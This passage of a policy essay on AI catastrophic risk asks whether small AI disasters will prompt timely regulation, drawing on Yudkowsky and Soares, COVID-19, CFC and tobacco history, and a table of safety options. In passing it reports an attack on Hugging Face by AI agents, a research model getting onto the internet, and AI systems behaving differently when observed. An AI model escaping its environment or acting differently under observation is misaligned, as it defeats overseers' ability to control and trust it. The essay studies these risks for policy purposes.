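Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of advanced AI, are skeptical of the hope that a small AI disaster will persuade governments to prevent a large one. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive. Any smaller disaster would therefore involve a weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say they needed to build better AI to defend against the next one.

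Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their main historical example. Before the pandemic, some experts were already worried about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility should have been enough to stop the riskiest experiments. In August 2025 such research was continuing around the world with few limits, which they blame partly on the subject having become politically divisive.

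They also argue that engineers learn from accidents only when they understand their machines. After a fire killed three astronauts in Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable causes to particular wires and materials and to the oxygen in the cabin. When an AI model misbehaves, developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

The Hugging Face attack supports only part of this pessimism. Investigators found a likely motive for the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI changed how it runs its tests. But nobody could identify a specific defect that caused the behaviour, and a research model got onto the internet again in September. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a warning to help only if people have already decided what it would mean and what they would do, which is also the reason for making commitments in advance.

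### How far does the comparison hold?

Four features of AI could make the delay worse than it was for earlier hazards. AI abilities have been doubling in months, whereas cigarette sales and CO₂ emissions took decades to double. Developers hold much of the best evidence, as the lead industry did. AI systems, unlike CFCs or cigarettes, may behave differently when observed. A country that slows down alone may also fall behind its rivals.

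That last problem resembles the one that weakened the climate treaties, but whether the comparison holds depends on what governments believe. If they think a misaligned system would harm the country that built it, caution is in their own interest, as cutting CFCs was for the United States. But each will be tempted to continue development if they think the danger is small and the military advantage large.

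Measurement is another difficulty. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (Second Thoughts, 2023) points out that scientists can measure global warming objectively but have no comparable measure of AI risk. The essay also predicts that safe AI will never undercut unsafe AI on price the way solar power now undercuts coal. This may be too pessimistic, because a system that does what its users want is also a better product, although customers will pay only for the kinds of safety they can see.

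Other differences could make the response faster. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so governments could regulate them as easily as they regulated the makers of CFCs. A company can also stop a training run in a day, whereas a country needs decades to replace its power stations. This advantage is limited because other developers are only months behind and would have to stop too.

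The heads of several AI companies have also warned publicly that their technology could be catastrophic, which no cigarette or oil company did at a comparable stage. This could spare governments a repeat of the years they spent arguing with industry about whether smoking was dangerous. However, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that talk of future extinction serves the companies, because it draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's warning and then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United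 States.

The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it, and Kayser-Bril offers no direct evidence of what the executives intended. Many people who issue the same warnings have nothing to sell, and a self-serving warning can still be true. A better test of sincerity is whether a company supports binding rules that would cost it money. Even then its motives may be mixed, as DuPont's were when it supported limits on CFCs, but those limits still helped the ozone layer.

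### What each option would change

Safety measures can bring evidence sooner, shorten the response lag, or give some protection even if no clear evidence comes in time.

| Option | Earlier evidence | Shorter lag | Protection without clear evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required disclosure and incident reports | Yes | A little | No |
| Testing by outsiders | Yes | A little | No |
| Commitments tied to test results | A little | Yes | Only if developers have to show safety |
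| Legal power to halt training or release | No | Yes | Only if suspicion is enough |
| Resilience | No | A little | Partly |
| Slowing development now | More time to find it | No, but more time to respond | Partly |

The first four options mostly help when a warning comes. In the earlier example of lead times, neither faster evidence nor a shorter lag helped in the one case in five where the evidence came too late. Resilience helps a little in such cases. Better computer security would have made the attack on Hugging Face harder, regardless of the agents' goals, but it might not stop a much more capable system. Slowing development is the only option in the table that leaves more time for all the others, but it also has the biggest drawback, because it postpones the benefits of AI for everyone.

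How much of this a person should support depends less than one might expect on how likely they think a catastrophe is. The rule used for swine flu implies that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent should both accept any measure that costs less than a hundredth of the loss it would prevent. Disclosure, incident reports and outside testing probably meet that standard, even allowing for a good chance that they fail. A long halt to development might be justified only on the second person's estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations because nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. They prefer policies that would still be useful, or at least harmless, if their own view of AI proved wrong, so they favour many of the same cheap measures.

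*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from AI as Normal Technology, concedes that "by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late". It adds that governments have to set priorities and do not prepare for alien invasions either. That is a fair reply to a demand for drastic restrictions based on speculation alone, but a poor reason to postpone the measures that would supply the evidence, since these take time to set up. Outside testers need experience with ordinary models before they can recognise an abnormal one, just as doctors in the 1920s needed to know how much lead was normal before they could tell how much petrol was adding.
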